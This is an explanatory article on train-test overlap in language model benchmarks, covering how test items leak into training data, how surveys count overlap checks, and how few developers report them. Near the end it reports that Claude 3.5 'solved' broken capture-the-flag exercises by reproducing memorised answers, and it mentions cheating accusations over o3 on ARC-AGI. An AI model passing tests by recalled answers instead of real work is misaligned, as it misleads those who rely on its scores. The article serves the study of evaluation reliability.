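# How often published studies of large language models check for overlap between training and test data

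## What counts as checking for overlap between training and test data?

A large language model is a program that produces text after learning from a very large body of existing text. Developers and researchers compare these models by their scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with a scoring rule. MMLU, one of the most widely used, has thousands of multiple-choice questions from dozens of academic and professional subjects. If the MMLU questions were in the text a model learned from, the model may be reproducing memorised answers, so readers can't safely conclude from a high score that it can answer new questions of that kind.

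Researchers call this problem contamination, leakage or train-test overlap, and their definitions differ. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2024), in *Language model developers should report train-test overlap*, define overlap as the extent to which test data appears in the training data. They prefer the word to "contamination" because overlap is not always harmful. Cheng, Chang and Wu (2025), in *A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models*, refer to unintended overlap, which would exclude deliberate training on a test. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) counts paraphrases, translations and discussions of test items as well as exact copies. A broad definition works best for interpreting scores, one that counts any test items or close equivalents in a model's training data, regardless of who put them there or at what stage.

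### Why the old separation broke down

Training data includes the text used in every stage of a model's training. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the technical report on six models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes a typical sequence of stages. In pretraining, which takes most of the computing power, the model predicts the next token (a word or part of one) in web pages, code, mathematics and scientific papers, and the training program adjusts the model's parameters to improve its predictions. Most of the six models went through 15 to 22 trillion tokens in this stage. Mid-training continues the process on a smaller, more carefully chosen collection. In post-training, the model attempts tasks, a program scores the results, and the developers reinforce the successful attempts. They also train the model on demonstrations of good work. Testing does not change the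 parameters. Someone gives the model the benchmark's questions, collects its answers and scores them.

Machine learning researchers have long had a convention of keeping training and test data separate. According to Zhang and colleagues, the designer of an evaluation generally specified both a training set and a test set, and researchers trained on one and tested on the other. Developers now assemble their own training data, largely from the web, and often do not release it. Evaluation designers choose only the test items, and often publish them on the web too, so no one controls both sets. The training data are also far too large for anyone to read through.

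### How test items enter training data

The simplest way for test data to enter training data is copying. Designers post benchmarks on GitHub, a site for sharing code, or Hugging Face, a site for sharing datasets and models, and web crawlers collect the files. According to *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026), new benchmarks also spread quickly across repositories, discussion forums and derived datasets, so blocking the original file removes only one of many sources.

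Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Infini-gram mini*, traced some of these copies, which were presumably posted without any intent to leak a test. They built a search engine over 46 terabytes of text, mostly from the web, and looked up items from 24 benchmarks. A blog post quoted a question from GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, as a sample. GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, appeared mainly through a Hugging Face dataset that reused the problems with errors in the solutions to test whether models could spot them. A research paper used an item from OpenbookQA, a question-answering benchmark, as a worked example.

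Overlap can also arise when a benchmark and the training data draw on the same source, even if nobody copied the benchmark. SQuAD, a reading-comprehension benchmark, consists of questions about passages from Wikipedia, which is a staple of training data. Xu and colleagues found 40.1% of a 1,000-item SQuAD sample in DCLM-baseline, a filtered collection of web text. They searched for the passages, so the questions may or may not have been there too. SWE-bench, which tests whether models can fix real faults in software projects on GitHub, has a similar weakness, and one of its items matched a page on a site that records proposed code changes. Overlap also develops as a test ages. Of the 30 problems in the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, none appeared in two older collections, but 3 appeared in a web crawl from January 2025. One of those matches traced back to the website that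 publishes the exams.

Researchers can also expose test data to a model's developer by running the test on the model. *Leak, Cheat, Repeat* (Balloccu, Schmidtová and colleagues, 2024) reviewed papers from the first year of ChatGPT. At that time, OpenAI's policy allowed it to train on text entered on the ChatGPT website, but not on text sent through its programming interface. Of 212 relevant papers, 90 had used the website, and together they exposed an estimated 4.7 million samples from 263 benchmarks. This estimate may be too high because Balloccu and colleagues assumed that the whole dataset was entered whenever a paper did not mention sampling. It may also be too low because they counted only the largest exposure when several papers used the same dataset. The review does not establish how much of the data OpenAI could have trained on was actually used.

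Test items can also enter training data through synthetic data, meaning text that one model writes to train another. Such data is now used on a large scale, and *K2-Horizon* reports about 10 trillion synthetic tokens in pretraining. A model that has memorised test items can reproduce them in the text it writes. *QVAC Genesis III* (2026), which describes a synthetic corpus of scientific and mathematical text, reports 17 documents containing such items among 159.6 million. All 17 came from a part of the corpus where the generating model had repeated GSM8K and MMLU questions word for word. Developers may also build synthetic exercises directly from benchmark problems.

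A small percentage of training data can match a much larger percentage of a test. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) checked post-training data against 30 benchmarks for paraphrases and translations as well as exact copies. The developers removed 20,671 samples, around 0.09% of the data. Those samples matched 1,808 benchmark questions, or 6.0% of those checked.

Some developers deliberately train on test data. *Gaperon* (2025), which presents a family of English and French models, openly describes a variant whose last 100 billion tokens of training data included benchmark test sets. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* lists adding test items to climb a leaderboard as one of the common ways that test data enters training data.

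### Acknowledging, avoiding and screening

Researchers who test a model can respond to the risk of overlap in three ways. They can acknowledge in the paper that overlap may affect their results. They can avoid it by using test items that the model is unlikely to have seen, such as new, private or rewritten ones. Or they can screen for it by searching the training data for the test items or by probing the model for signs that it has seen them.

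A study can acknowledge possible overlap in a single sentence without checking for it. In *DePro*, Parvez and colleagues (2026) studied how well ChatGPT-5 corrects faulty solutions to problems from Codeforces, a programming-contest website. Under "threats to validity", where software researchers list possible flaws in their own work, they call overlap a significant threat and note that some of the problems may be in the model's training data. They report no check and do not adjust their results.

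Avoiding overlap takes more work. *LLMs and Fuzzing in Tandem* (2025), which studies whether models can work out the conditions a program needs in order to run correctly, uses test programs written from scratch and kept in private repositories that web crawlers can't reach. Other studies use items that appeared after the model's training cutoff, the date after which no new text entered its training data. Others alter the code or phrasing of an existing programming test while keeping what the program does. These methods all lower the chance of overlap but don't measure it.

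*The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) is a clear example of screening for overlap. The study tests a way of selecting training text, and the selected text might have helped only because it contained test questions. The researchers therefore searched the training corpora for runs of 13 consecutive words or tokens that also occurred in a test item, a method called n-gram matching. In one corpus they flagged 163 test items, dropped them and scored the models again. In one comparison the advantage of their method went from 2.05 to 2.10 percentage points, so the flagged items could not explain it. They also removed the overlap from the training data, and scores changed no more than they ordinarily do between runs. Researchers who lack the training data have to use black-box tests, which look for signs of memorisation in a model's outputs or in the probabilities it gives to words.

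Papers do not always fit one category. *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (2026), which tests whether models can find known security flaws in software, acknowledges that overlap cannot be ruled out. It also reports a manual reading of the records of the models' work, which found no explicit reliance on published descriptions of the flaws or on their repairs. This goes further than acknowledging possible overlap, but it is weak screening because a model can use a memorised answer without leaving any trace of where the answer came from. Two careful people sorting papers could well disagree about which category this one belongs in.

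A paper can acknowledge that training and test data may overlap without checking whether they do. Acknowledgement is the easiest response for surveys to count because it appears in the text, but readers may mistake a count of acknowledgements for a count of checks. In *Empirical and Sustainability Aspects of Software Engineering Research*, Williams, Aleti and colleagues (2025) examined 177 papers with experiments on language models from the 2023 to 2025 meetings of ICSE, the leading software engineering conference, and found that 58 (32.8%) discuss overlap as a threat to validity. They point out that some papers acknowledge the problem without offering any remedy, and they found only three that specifically tackle overlap or memorisation.

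*The Hidden Methodological Layer* (2026), a survey of software engineering studies that use language models as research tools, also relies on what researchers report. It covers every kind of threat connected with the models, but records a threat only where a study reports it explicitly. It does this separately for each task a model performed, because some studies discuss the risks of one use of a model but not another. This method measures reporting accurately, but it cannot show whether anyone searched for test items, and it will miss researchers who chose fresh test items without explaining why.

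### Removing duplicates and removing test items

Readers of developers' reports can also mistake "deduplication" for decontamination. Deduplication usually means removing repeated documents within the training corpus, so that the model does not train on many copies of the same web page. Decontamination means removing text from the training data, before training, if it matches test items.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, distinguishes deduplication from decontamination. To deduplicate, the company's engineers compared training documents with one another. They first looked for identical content, then used compact numerical signatures to find likely near-copies, and in most cases then counted the edits needed to turn one document into the other. When two documents were similar enough, the engineers dropped the lower-ranked one. To decontaminate, they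 compared training documents with test items and removed any document that contained at least 30% of an item's distinct 13-token sequences.

Deduplication on its own does little about overlap between training and test data, because it keeps one copy of each page. A page with a test question on it stays in the corpus whether it occurred once or ten times. Deduplication also finds different things from a search for test items. *QVAC Genesis III* reports 1,729 near-duplicate documents and 17 documents with test items.

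Many authors nevertheless use "deduplication" both for removing duplicates within training data and for removing overlap between training and test data. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) discusses deduplication as a way to prevent benchmark leakage, and *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* uses "n-gram deduplication" in the same sense. Williams and colleagues apply the term to removing duplicates across training, validation and test sets. If a model report mentions only "deduplication", readers can't tell whether anyone compared the training data with a test.

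### Who can check what

How researchers can check for overlap depends on their access to the model and its data. An open-data model has public training data, which anyone can search. Many models are open only in the sense that the developer releases the parameters but not the data. In the table below, these models count as closed.

| | Developer | Outsider, open-data model | Outsider, closed model |
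|---|---|---|---|
| Remove test items before training | Yes | No | No |
| Search the training data for test items | Yes | Yes | No |
| Run black-box tests | Yes | Yes | Yes, sometimes from output text alone |
| Use new, private or rewritten test items | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The entry on black-box tests for closed models covers more than one level of access, and researchers with less access can run fewer tests. *A Comprehensive Survey of Contamination Detection Methods in Large Language Models* (Ravaut, Ding and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes researchers who have a model's parameters, those who can see only the probabilities it gives to possible next tokens, and those who can see only the text it returns.

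Developers are best placed to check for overlap, but they choose which benchmarks to check against. *K2-Horizon* scanned its training data for items from 208 benchmarks but removed matches only for the 18 on which it reports results. In the completed part of the work, this removed 88,625 documents. It also warns that its method will not find paraphrased or translated items. *Olmo 3* (2025), which also has open training data, concentrated on mid-training and the long-context stage after it, citing evidence that models memorise most strongly near the end of training. An outsider who picks a different benchmark may therefore encounter overlap that the developer had no reason to remove.

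Outsiders can search an open-data model's training data for overlap. *Gaperon* notes that with a closed model they can only trust the developer. It adds that even published data does not fully prove what a model was trained on, because confirming it would mean repeating an enormous training run. Closed models are common in the research that surveys cover. Williams and colleagues examined 177 papers and found that 106 used at least one commercial model. Researchers using those models would ordinarily have had no training data to search, so they could only acknowledge overlap, avoid it or try a black-box test.

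## How is a survey of checking practices compiled?

To find out how often researchers acknowledge, avoid or screen for overlap, surveyors collect papers, read them and sort them. The percentage they report depends on which papers they collected and what they told their reviewers to look for. *Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2025) describes its procedure in enough detail to follow most of the steps, including the instructions given to reviewers and how well the reviewers agreed. It surveys computer security research that relies on language models, looking for nine recurring methodological flaws, which it calls pitfalls. One is data leakage, which includes overlap between training and test data.

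### Choosing the papers

Surveyors first decide which venues and what period to cover. Evertz and colleagues took papers published between January 2023 and December 2024 at eight leading conferences, four in security and four in software engineering. Their rates may not apply to work published elsewhere, because researchers who publish in journals, at smaller conferences or only as preprints may have different habits, and reviewers at leading conferences may insist on a statement about leakage that others would not ask for. The period matters because habits also change over time. Researchers who published in early 2023 would mostly have done their experiments before ChatGPT came out in November 2022.

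The next step is a keyword search. Evertz and colleagues searched titles and abstracts for eleven terms, including some as broad as "transformer" and "learning", and got more than 1,000 candidates. Broad terms bring in many irrelevant papers that someone has to remove by hand, but narrow terms miss relevant papers, such as one whose abstract names only a particular model. The terms should also describe the subject of the papers, not the practice that the surveyors want to count. A search for "contamination" would mostly find papers that mention it, so almost every paper in the sample would appear to acknowledge the problem.

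Surveyors then read the abstracts, and the full texts where necessary, to decide which candidates belong. Evertz and colleagues kept papers that evaluate the security or safety of language models or apply the models to security tasks. For example, they dropped a paper that used language models to write code comments, because that task has no direct bearing on security. They also required the model to be essential, meaning that the main contribution would have been impossible without it. This left 72 papers. Deciding whether a model is essential takes judgement, and a looser reading would have let in papers where a model plays a minor part. Researchers who used a model in this way may have had less reason to think about leakage, so including their papers could have lowered the rate of discussion.

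People who screen abstracts also miss relevant papers. Most of the evidence comes from medicine, where reviewers routinely screen thousands of abstracts. *Characteristics and recovery methods of studies falsely excluded during literature screening* cites a randomised trial in which a single reviewer missed 13% of relevant studies on average and two reviewers missed 3%. *Increasing the efficiency of study selection for systematic reviews* cites a median of 5% for single reviewers, with a range from 0 to 58%. It also cites an analysis in which relying on a single reviewer substantially changed the conclusions in three of six screenings. Evertz and colleagues describe their screening as manual but do not state how many people read each abstract.

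Missing 13% of the relevant papers at random makes the sample smaller but does not bias the estimated percentage of papers that check for overlap. The estimate becomes misleading when the missed papers differ from the rest, as they might if screeners tended to overlook papers that mention language models only briefly.

Some surveyors now use language models to help select papers. *Early Reflections on How Large Language Models are Reshaping Software Engineering Research* (2026) combined keywords with labels from language models and added manual checks at several stages. Nobody checked the papers on which all three sources of labels agreed, so any relevant paper that all three missed would have stayed out of the sample. *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* (2026) tested how well models screen papers and found their performance modest. The published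 reviews that supplied the correct answers for this test may have been in the models' training data.

### Writing the coding guide

Once the sample is fixed, reviewers need a coding guide, which defines the labels and gives rules for applying them. Evertz and colleagues refined theirs after a pilot review of a small subset of papers. For each pitfall, reviewers considered whether it could apply to the paper at all, whether it was present, whether it affected all the results or only some, and whether the paper discussed it. They then chose one of six labels:

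- does not apply
- not present
- partly present (it affects only some of the results)
- present (it affects the paper throughout)
- likely present (strong indirect evidence, but no explicit evidence)
- unclear from text

Reviewers need the "likely present" label because outsiders usually can't inspect a model's training data. A reviewer would use it, for example, if a test set was public before the training cutoff of a model trained on large amounts of web text. This inference is reasonable, but it is much weaker evidence than finding a test item in the training data. When Evertz and colleagues probed seven models for a prominent public dataset, they found no evidence that any had trained on it.

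The guide defines leakage more broadly than overlap. Its definition covers any information in the training data that would be unavailable in real use, including data from after the time when the model is supposed to make its prediction. A model could have such information without having seen any test items. *Chasing Shadows* therefore counts other forms of leakage along with overlap, and it does not separate the two.

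The guide also doesn't clearly separate "present" from "likely present". It gives GPT-4 as an example of "likely present", because OpenAI has not published detailed sources for its training data. Yet reviewers are supposed to choose "present" when the research community widely assumes that the data was included, even without clear proof, as with Wikipedia. Two careful reviewers could therefore choose different labels for a paper that tests GPT-4 on questions from Wikipedia.

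Surveyors can find ambiguities in their coding guide by looking at where coders disagree. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) recommends reviewing those cases and revising the guide until further clarification resolves no more disagreements. It also suggests having several language models code the texts and sending people those on which the models disagree, since these are more likely to expose a flaw in the guide than texts picked at random.

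### Coding each paper twice

A single reader can easily overlook a sentence in a long paper. In *More Than 63% of IEEE VIS Research Liable to be Retracted?!* (2026), researchers looked for statements of ethics approval in papers from a visualisation conference, with one person coding each year. At least one statement appeared only in a figure. When the researchers compared the human coding with ChatGPT's analysis, the human coder was right in 14 of the complete mismatches for the 2025 papers and ChatGPT in 11. Statements about overlap could be just as easy to miss, especially in an appendix. Since readers are more likely to overlook a statement than to imagine one, such errors probably make rates of acknowledgement too low.

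Mathes, Klaßen and Pieper (2017), in *Frequency of data extraction errors and methods to increase data extraction quality*, gathered six studies of the errors reviewers make when they extract data from medical papers. In one study, half of the systematic reviews contained errors. In another, based on 30 trials, two people who extracted the data independently made fewer errors than one person whose work a second person verified, but took 49 minutes longer on average. Mathes and colleagues call the evidence behind the established standards weak. The studies also concern numerical results, which reviewers can get wrong in more ways than a yes-or-no answer about whether a paper mentions overlap.

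Evertz and colleagues had two people code every paper independently. They had fifteen reviewers, assigned exactly two to each paper, and tried to match the topic to the reviewers' expertise. Neither reviewer saw the other's labels in the first phase. To measure how well the reviewers agreed, they used a statistic called kappa (κ), which corrects for the agreement that would arise by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

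Evertz and colleagues measured agreement between reviewers with Fleiss' κ, which allows different pairs of reviewers to code different papers. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

Correcting for chance agreement can reverse which label seems more reliable. *Are We Just Applying LLMs?* (2026), a survey of software engineering research, used a language model to code papers and compared its labels with those of two people on 88 papers. On a label with three options, the model agreed with the two people on 83.0% and 86.4% of papers. Agreement was lower, between 67.0% and 81.8%, on a label for the problem that a paper addresses. Yet κ, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.588 to 0.679 for the first label and 0.640 to 0.801 for the second, because the coders were more likely to match by chance on the first.

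Evertz and colleagues call their overall agreement solid and give a mean κ of 0.55, but the nine values for individual pitfalls in their appendix average 0.50. The κ for data leakage is only 0.28, which the appendix describes as "fair" and which is the second lowest of the nine. The κ for prompt sensitivity, the pitfall of relying on a single wording of the instructions to a model, is 0.77.

The κ of 0.28 suggests that the two reviewers initially gave the same leakage label to about half of the 72 papers. This rough estimate assumes that their first labels were distributed much like their final ones, in which case they would agree by chance on at most about 30% of papers. Some of the disagreements were probably small, but Fleiss' κ in its usual form treats "present" against "likely present" as a complete disagreement, just like "present" against "not present". The appendix gives no separate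 figure for agreement on whether each paper discussed leakage, which is the judgement that matters most for counting acknowledgement and may well have been easier to make.

Other surveys have reached much higher agreement. *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026) surveys research on protecting systems that retrieve documents before answering a question. Its 32 annotators had to score at least 95% on a 100-item test before pairs of them coded 824 full texts, with a κ of 0.87 on the main label. The training may have helped, but agreement also depends on the question being coded. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026) covers how language researchers report the use of human annotators. Its human coders reached a κ of 0.90 on the level of agreement that a paper reported and 0.54 on the number of annotators per item.

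When the two reviewers disagreed, Evertz and colleagues had them discuss the paper one-to-one. Any case they could not settle went to a larger group, which included ten of the fifteen reviewers. Only 25 of the 648 decisions (nine pitfalls for each of 72 papers), or 3.9%, went to the group. In *Protection Is Not One Event*, a third reviewer decided instead.

Both procedures produce a single label for each paper, but neither guarantees that the label is correct. The more persuasive reviewer may prevail, or both may have misread the paper in the same way. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (2026) notes this limit for its own survey of 257 papers. Two automated annotators gave exactly the same labels to 84.4% of the papers, which measures their consistency, not their accuracy. Outsiders would find it hard to audit the labels in *Chasing Shadows*, because Evertz and colleagues list the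 72 papers but do not reveal which pitfalls they found in which paper, to avoid damaging anyone's reputation.

### Several rates from one set of labels

The last step is to turn the labels into a rate. Evertz and colleagues found leakage present in 15 papers, seven of which discussed it. It was partly present in another five, two of which discussed it, and likely present in another 27, only one of which discussed it. These counts give at least six different percentages, depending on the choice of numerator and denominator.

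| What the rate describes | Count | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with leakage present, partly present or likely present | 47 of 72 | 65% |
| Papers with leakage present or partly present | 20 of 72 | 28% |
| Papers in any of the three groups that discuss leakage | 10 of 47 | 21% |
| Papers with leakage present or partly present that discuss it | 9 of 20 | 45% |
| Papers with leakage likely present that discuss it | 1 of 27 | 4% |
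| All papers, counting those recorded as discussing leakage | 10 of 72 | 14% |

The rate of discussion depends heavily on the "likely present" label. If the guide had told reviewers to mark those 27 papers "unclear from text", the rate would have been 45% instead of 21%. The gap could exist because researchers discuss leakage more readily when the evidence for it is strong. A discussion of leakage may also sometimes have supplied the evidence, since a paper reporting that its test data was in the training data is easy to label "present". The counts alone are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

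The figure of 14% also needs care, because reviewers recorded whether a paper discussed a pitfall only if they had labelled the pitfall present, partly present or likely present. If a team searched the training data, found no test items and reported the search, the reviewers would probably have marked leakage as "not present" and left the team's discussion out of the count. The count of ten papers out of 72 that discuss leakage is therefore a minimum. For the same reason, the survey has no count of papers that successfully avoided overlap or screened for it.

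The denominator matters when comparing surveys. The 33% rate of acknowledgement that Williams and colleagues found is a share of all the papers they examined. The closest equivalent in *Chasing Shadows* is 10 of 72, which is a minimum. The 21% rate is not comparable because it covers only papers that the reviewers had already judged to have a problem. Neither percentage is equivalent to the 15.7% in Evertz and colleagues' abstract, which is the share of pitfalls, across all nine kinds, that authors discussed.

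A later section of *Chasing Shadows* says the data leakage pitfall "occurs in 57% of all papers we considered", without explaining the difference from 65%. That would be 41 of 72 papers, but no combination of the three published counts gives 41. Adding "present" and "likely present" comes closest, at 42 papers or 58%. The prevalence of another pitfall, context truncation, also changes between sections, from 33% to 28%. The later section may contain figures from an earlier round of labelling, but that is a guess. The slides that Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2026) prepared for the NDSS security conference give 47 of 72 for leakage, so 65% is the better figure to cite.

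### When to use a confidence interval

Ten of 47 is a small count, and changing the label on a single paper would move the rate by about two percentage points. Statisticians express the uncertainty of a proportion from a small sample with a confidence interval. The Wilson interval is a common choice because it behaves well when the sample is small or the proportion is near zero. For a proportion p among n papers, its limits are:

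[p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

For 95% confidence, z is 1.96. With p = 10/47 and n = 47, the interval is centred at 23.4% and extends 11.5 points either way, from about 12% to 35%.

This interval is useful when someone treats the 47 papers as a sample from a larger body of research, such as security papers at other conferences or in later years. It isn't needed for the rate among papers in scope at the eight conferences over the two years, because Evertz and colleagues set out to include all of them. That rate has no sampling uncertainty, though errors in screening and coding could still affect it.

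The range of 12% to 35% covers only the uncertainty that comes from drawing a small random sample. These papers were not a random sample, because they came from selective conferences during two years when research practice was changing quickly. The calculation also assumes that every label is correct, although agreement on the labels was low (κ = 0.28). The real uncertainty about security research in general must therefore be wider, but there is no formula for how much wider.

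### Catalogues of known overlap

Some projects collect cases of overlap instead of surveying papers. The organisers of the 2024 Workshop on Data Contamination (CONDA) invited researchers to submit evidence to a public database. *Data Contamination Report from the 2024 CONDA Shared Task* (Sainz, García-Ferrero and colleagues, 2024) describes the database as of June 2024, when it had 566 submissions from 23 contributors. Each entry names a benchmark and either a training corpus or a model, and gives the estimated percentage of the benchmark that the corpus or model contains. Contributors also had to say whether the evidence came from searching the data or probing the model, and to supply the evidence or cite a paper that reported it. They submitted entries through GitHub, where others could discuss them before the organisers accepted them.

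The report counts 432 cases of contamination and 144 cases in which the contributor found none. The total of 576 is ten more than the number of submissions, and the report does not explain the discrepancy. It also gives the number of contaminated sources as 91 in one place, but elsewhere it lists 42 sources and 91 benchmark datasets. The report treats any percentage above zero as contamination, so a benchmark with a handful of matching items counts the same as one that appears in full.

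Of the 576 entries, 432 (75%) report overlap, but the share among all checks may differ because contributors chose what to submit and may have been more interested in reporting overlap than its absence. They also concentrated on well-known corpora and models, and one analysis of a large corpus can produce dozens of entries. C4, a widely used collection of web text, accounts for 35 of the reported cases. Sainz and colleagues describe their collection as a small sample and caution that the entries are hard to compare because the methods behind them differ so much.

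A survey begins with a list of papers, or of model developers in the case of Zhang and colleagues' count of 30, and then establishes which of them report a check. A catalogue like the CONDA database has no such list, so it cannot show how often researchers check. Researchers who never looked for overlap are missing from it, as are those who looked but submitted nothing. Someone who plans to test a model on a particular benchmark can still use the database to look up whether anyone has reported finding that benchmark in the model or in a corpus used to train it.

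### When a paper does not mention overlap

Surveys of published papers can count only what the papers report. Researchers sometimes run a check, find nothing and leave it out to stay within a conference's page limit. They may describe a check only in their code's documentation, which reviewers do not always read. They may also choose a model because its developer had already removed the relevant test items, and not think this worth mentioning. In medicine, comparisons of published trials with their protocols have shown that researchers took precautions their papers left out. Nobody appears to have made a similar comparison for overlap checks, so the number that go unreported is unknown.

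*Chasing Shadows* could count leakage against a paper whose team had checked for it but not reported the check. If a team used a public test set older than the model's training cutoff, searched for signs of memorisation and found none, but did not report the search, the reviewers would have had good reason to label leakage "likely present" and not discussed. The survey's finding that 37 of 47 papers did not discuss leakage therefore does not establish that 37 teams failed to check for it.

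Surveyors could find some unreported checks by writing to authors, although the answers would depend on memory and authors would have an incentive to present their work favourably. This would help estimate how often checks are run, but the rate of reporting is the relevant one for readers deciding whether to trust a paper's scores, because they can't take account of a check the paper doesn't mention.

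## How many model developers report overlap for their own models?

Outsiders can't search a closed model's training data, so interpreting its scores depends on what the developer has published. Zhang and colleagues found that nine of 30 developers had published enough for readers to judge the overlap for their main model. The count covers models with results released before 1 September 2024. They released it in October 2024 and presented it in 2025 at ICML, a leading machine learning conference, in a position paper arguing for a change in practice.

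### How the developers were scored

Zhang and colleagues, all at Stanford University, started with the developers on Stanford's public leaderboard for MMLU, then used a catalogue of AI models to add others they considered influential or relevant. The list includes large companies such as Google and Amazon, younger ones such as Mistral and xAI, and non-profit groups such as Ai2 and EleutherAI. The list covers prominent developers, so the result may not hold for lesser-known ones.

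For each developer, the researchers chose the latest flagship model with published benchmark results, which was not always the newest model. They assessed Alibaba's Qwen2 instead of Qwen2.5, and OpenAI's GPT-4 instead of GPT-4o. OpenAI published its GPT-4 report in March 2023, so its score reflects a decision made about 18 months before the cut-off. The researchers excluded developers with no results on public language benchmarks, such as Baidu, because the paper's argument concerns developers who publish scores.

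The next step was to collect each model's papers, technical reports and web pages and list the public benchmarks they gave results for. Zhang and colleagues read these documents and also searched them for terms including "contamination", "overlap" and "gram", which would find "n-gram" and "13-gram". They then gave each developer a score of 1 or 0. A developer could earn a 1 in either of two ways:

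- It had made its training data public, so that outsiders could measure overlap with any public benchmark.
- It had reported overlap for benchmarks on which it gave results, in enough detail to be meaningful and with a clear description of the method. Removing test items before training also counted, as an implicit overlap of zero.

Zhang and colleagues did not assess the quality of the methods, which they describe as inconsistent, opaque and often not comprehensive. A score of 1 therefore means only that a developer disclosed some useful information, not that overlap was low or that the check was thorough.

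They contacted every developer that scored 0 and invited it to dispute the score, point out anything they had missed, or provide new information for publication. They describe no similar review of the developers that scored 1, so the replies could raise the count but not lower it.

### What the nine passes consist of

Of the nine developers that passed, four (Ai2, EleutherAI, Together AI and BigCode) did so because their training data was public, whether or not they had checked for overlap themselves. Only the other five, or 17% of the 30 developers, had published an analysis or described how they filtered their data.

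Three of those five did so after Zhang and colleagues contacted them. Writer, which sells language models to businesses, ran a script the researchers had sent. Alibaba added an analysis to its Qwen2 report, and Apple specified which benchmarks it had filtered its data against. The appendix shows that the nine already include the "three additional models" for which the abstract mentions new information, so these do not bring the total to twelve.

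| Outcome | Developers | Share of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Public training data | 4 | 13% |
| Adequate analysis published before contact | 2 (OpenAI, Meta) | 7% |
| Adequate information published after contact | 3 (Writer, Alibaba, Apple) | 10% |
| Too little detail about the method | 1 (Google) | 3% |
| No analysis | 20 | 67% |

Without the outreach, six of the 30 developers would have passed instead of nine. Of the 26 that kept their training data closed, only OpenAI and Meta had published an adequate analysis on their own initiative. The outreach had limited success, since the number of developers scoring 0 fell only from 24 to 21. The paper's introduction gives the number that fell short as 23, but its table lists 21, which is consistent with nine of 30 passing.

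The 20 developers with no published analysis include Anthropic, Microsoft, NVIDIA, IBM and DeepSeek. Some may have checked for overlap without reporting it.

### What the five analyses covered

The five developers with closed data differed in how many benchmarks they covered and in what they treated as a match.

| Developer and model | Benchmarks covered | Method |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-4 | 6 of 8 | Flag a test item if any of three randomly chosen 50-character strings from it occurs in the training data |
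| Meta, Llama 3.1 | 15 | Flag an item if enough of its tokens fall within 8-token runs that also occur in the training data |
| Writer, Palmyra X V3 | 27 | N-gram matching |
| Alibaba, Qwen2 | 8 of 14 | Remove training text that shares a long enough sequence of tokens with a test item, then rescore the model without items that share a 13-token run |
| Apple, Apple Intelligence | 12 of 24 | Remove training documents that share runs of 4 to 13 tokens with a test item, unless the run is very common |

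A developer could pass despite large gaps in the benchmarks it covered. Alibaba reported nothing on overlap for six of its 14 benchmarks, including LiveCodeBench, a programming test. Apple's filtering did not cover HumanEval, another widely used programming test. For these benchmarks, readers learned no more about overlap than they would have from a developer that failed.

For each benchmark, Meta chose the threshold for flagging overlap that produced the largest significant difference between the model's score on the whole test and its score on the unflagged items. This singles out the overlap that seems to help the model most. The company Writer found some overlap on 13 of its 27 test sets.

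Even developers that use the same length of n-gram can report very different figures, because they summarise the matches in different ways. Zhang and colleagues describe three measures for a single test item:

- binary overlap = 1 if the item shares at least one n-gram with the training data, otherwise 0
- Jaccard overlap = shared n-grams / all n-grams in the item
- token overlap = tokens that fall within shared n-grams / all tokens in the item

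They illustrate the three measures with a twelve-word sentence, which contains ten runs of three words. Three of these runs occur in the training data, so binary overlap is 1 and Jaccard overlap is 3/10, or 30%. Two of the three runs overlap each other, so the three cover seven of the twelve words, and token overlap is 7/12, or 58%. OpenAI used a binary measure for GPT-3, Google used Jaccard overlap for PaLM, and Meta used token overlap for Llama 2. Percentages from different developers may therefore measure different quantities.

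A match can also be harmless. When Zhang and colleagues searched The Pile, a public training corpus from EleutherAI, they found leaked questions from MMLU and from MATH, a set of competition problems, but also a stock phrase from the LSAT, the American law school admission test: "Which one of the following could be a complete and accurate list of the". The phrase suggests that the corpus contains LSAT-style questions, but not necessarily the ones on the test. Other matches were quotations from news articles that appeared in both the corpus and a test set.

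### The case for requiring developers to report

Zhang and colleagues argue that any developer that publishes results on a public benchmark should either release its training data or publish overlap statistics. They compare this to the expectation that statisticians report confidence intervals. Developers already choose which benchmarks to report, and under this proposal they could also choose how to measure overlap.

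The comparison with confidence intervals, which show how far an estimate might be off, is imperfect because an overlap of 5% does not show how much the score would change without the affected items. OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba came closer to the statistical practice by also comparing scores with and without the flagged items.

The main argument for reporting overlap is that not reporting it erodes trust. Zhang and colleagues give the example of GPT-4's results on Codeforces problems, which they say OpenAI had claimed were free of contamination. According to a Twitter post they cite, the model solved all ten problems in a set from before 2021 and none in a more recent set. They write that overlap statistics would have made the role of overlap clear. I don't think the evidence shows this, because OpenAI had already made a statement about overlap, and GPT-4 is one of the nine models they counted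 as reporting it. Readers needed a more reliable check, which a reporting requirement would not guarantee if developers could choose their own method.

Another of their examples supports the proposal better. In March 2025 Anthropic reported rapid progress on "capture the flag" exercises, in which the solver breaks into a computer system to find a hidden string. Transluce, a research organisation, then found that Claude 3.5 "solved" some broken exercises by producing memorised answers. The hidden strings are usually distinctive, so a search of the training data would have had a good chance of finding any it contained.

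Some accusations of cheating on benchmarks remain unresolved because outsiders don't have the training data and have only indirect evidence on either side. For example, critics accused OpenAI of cheating with its o3 model on ARC-AGI, a benchmark of visual puzzles, and OpenAI denied it.

### The alternatives to reporting

Zhang and colleagues consider four other ways to deal with overlap and conclude that each is useful but none can replace reporting by developers.

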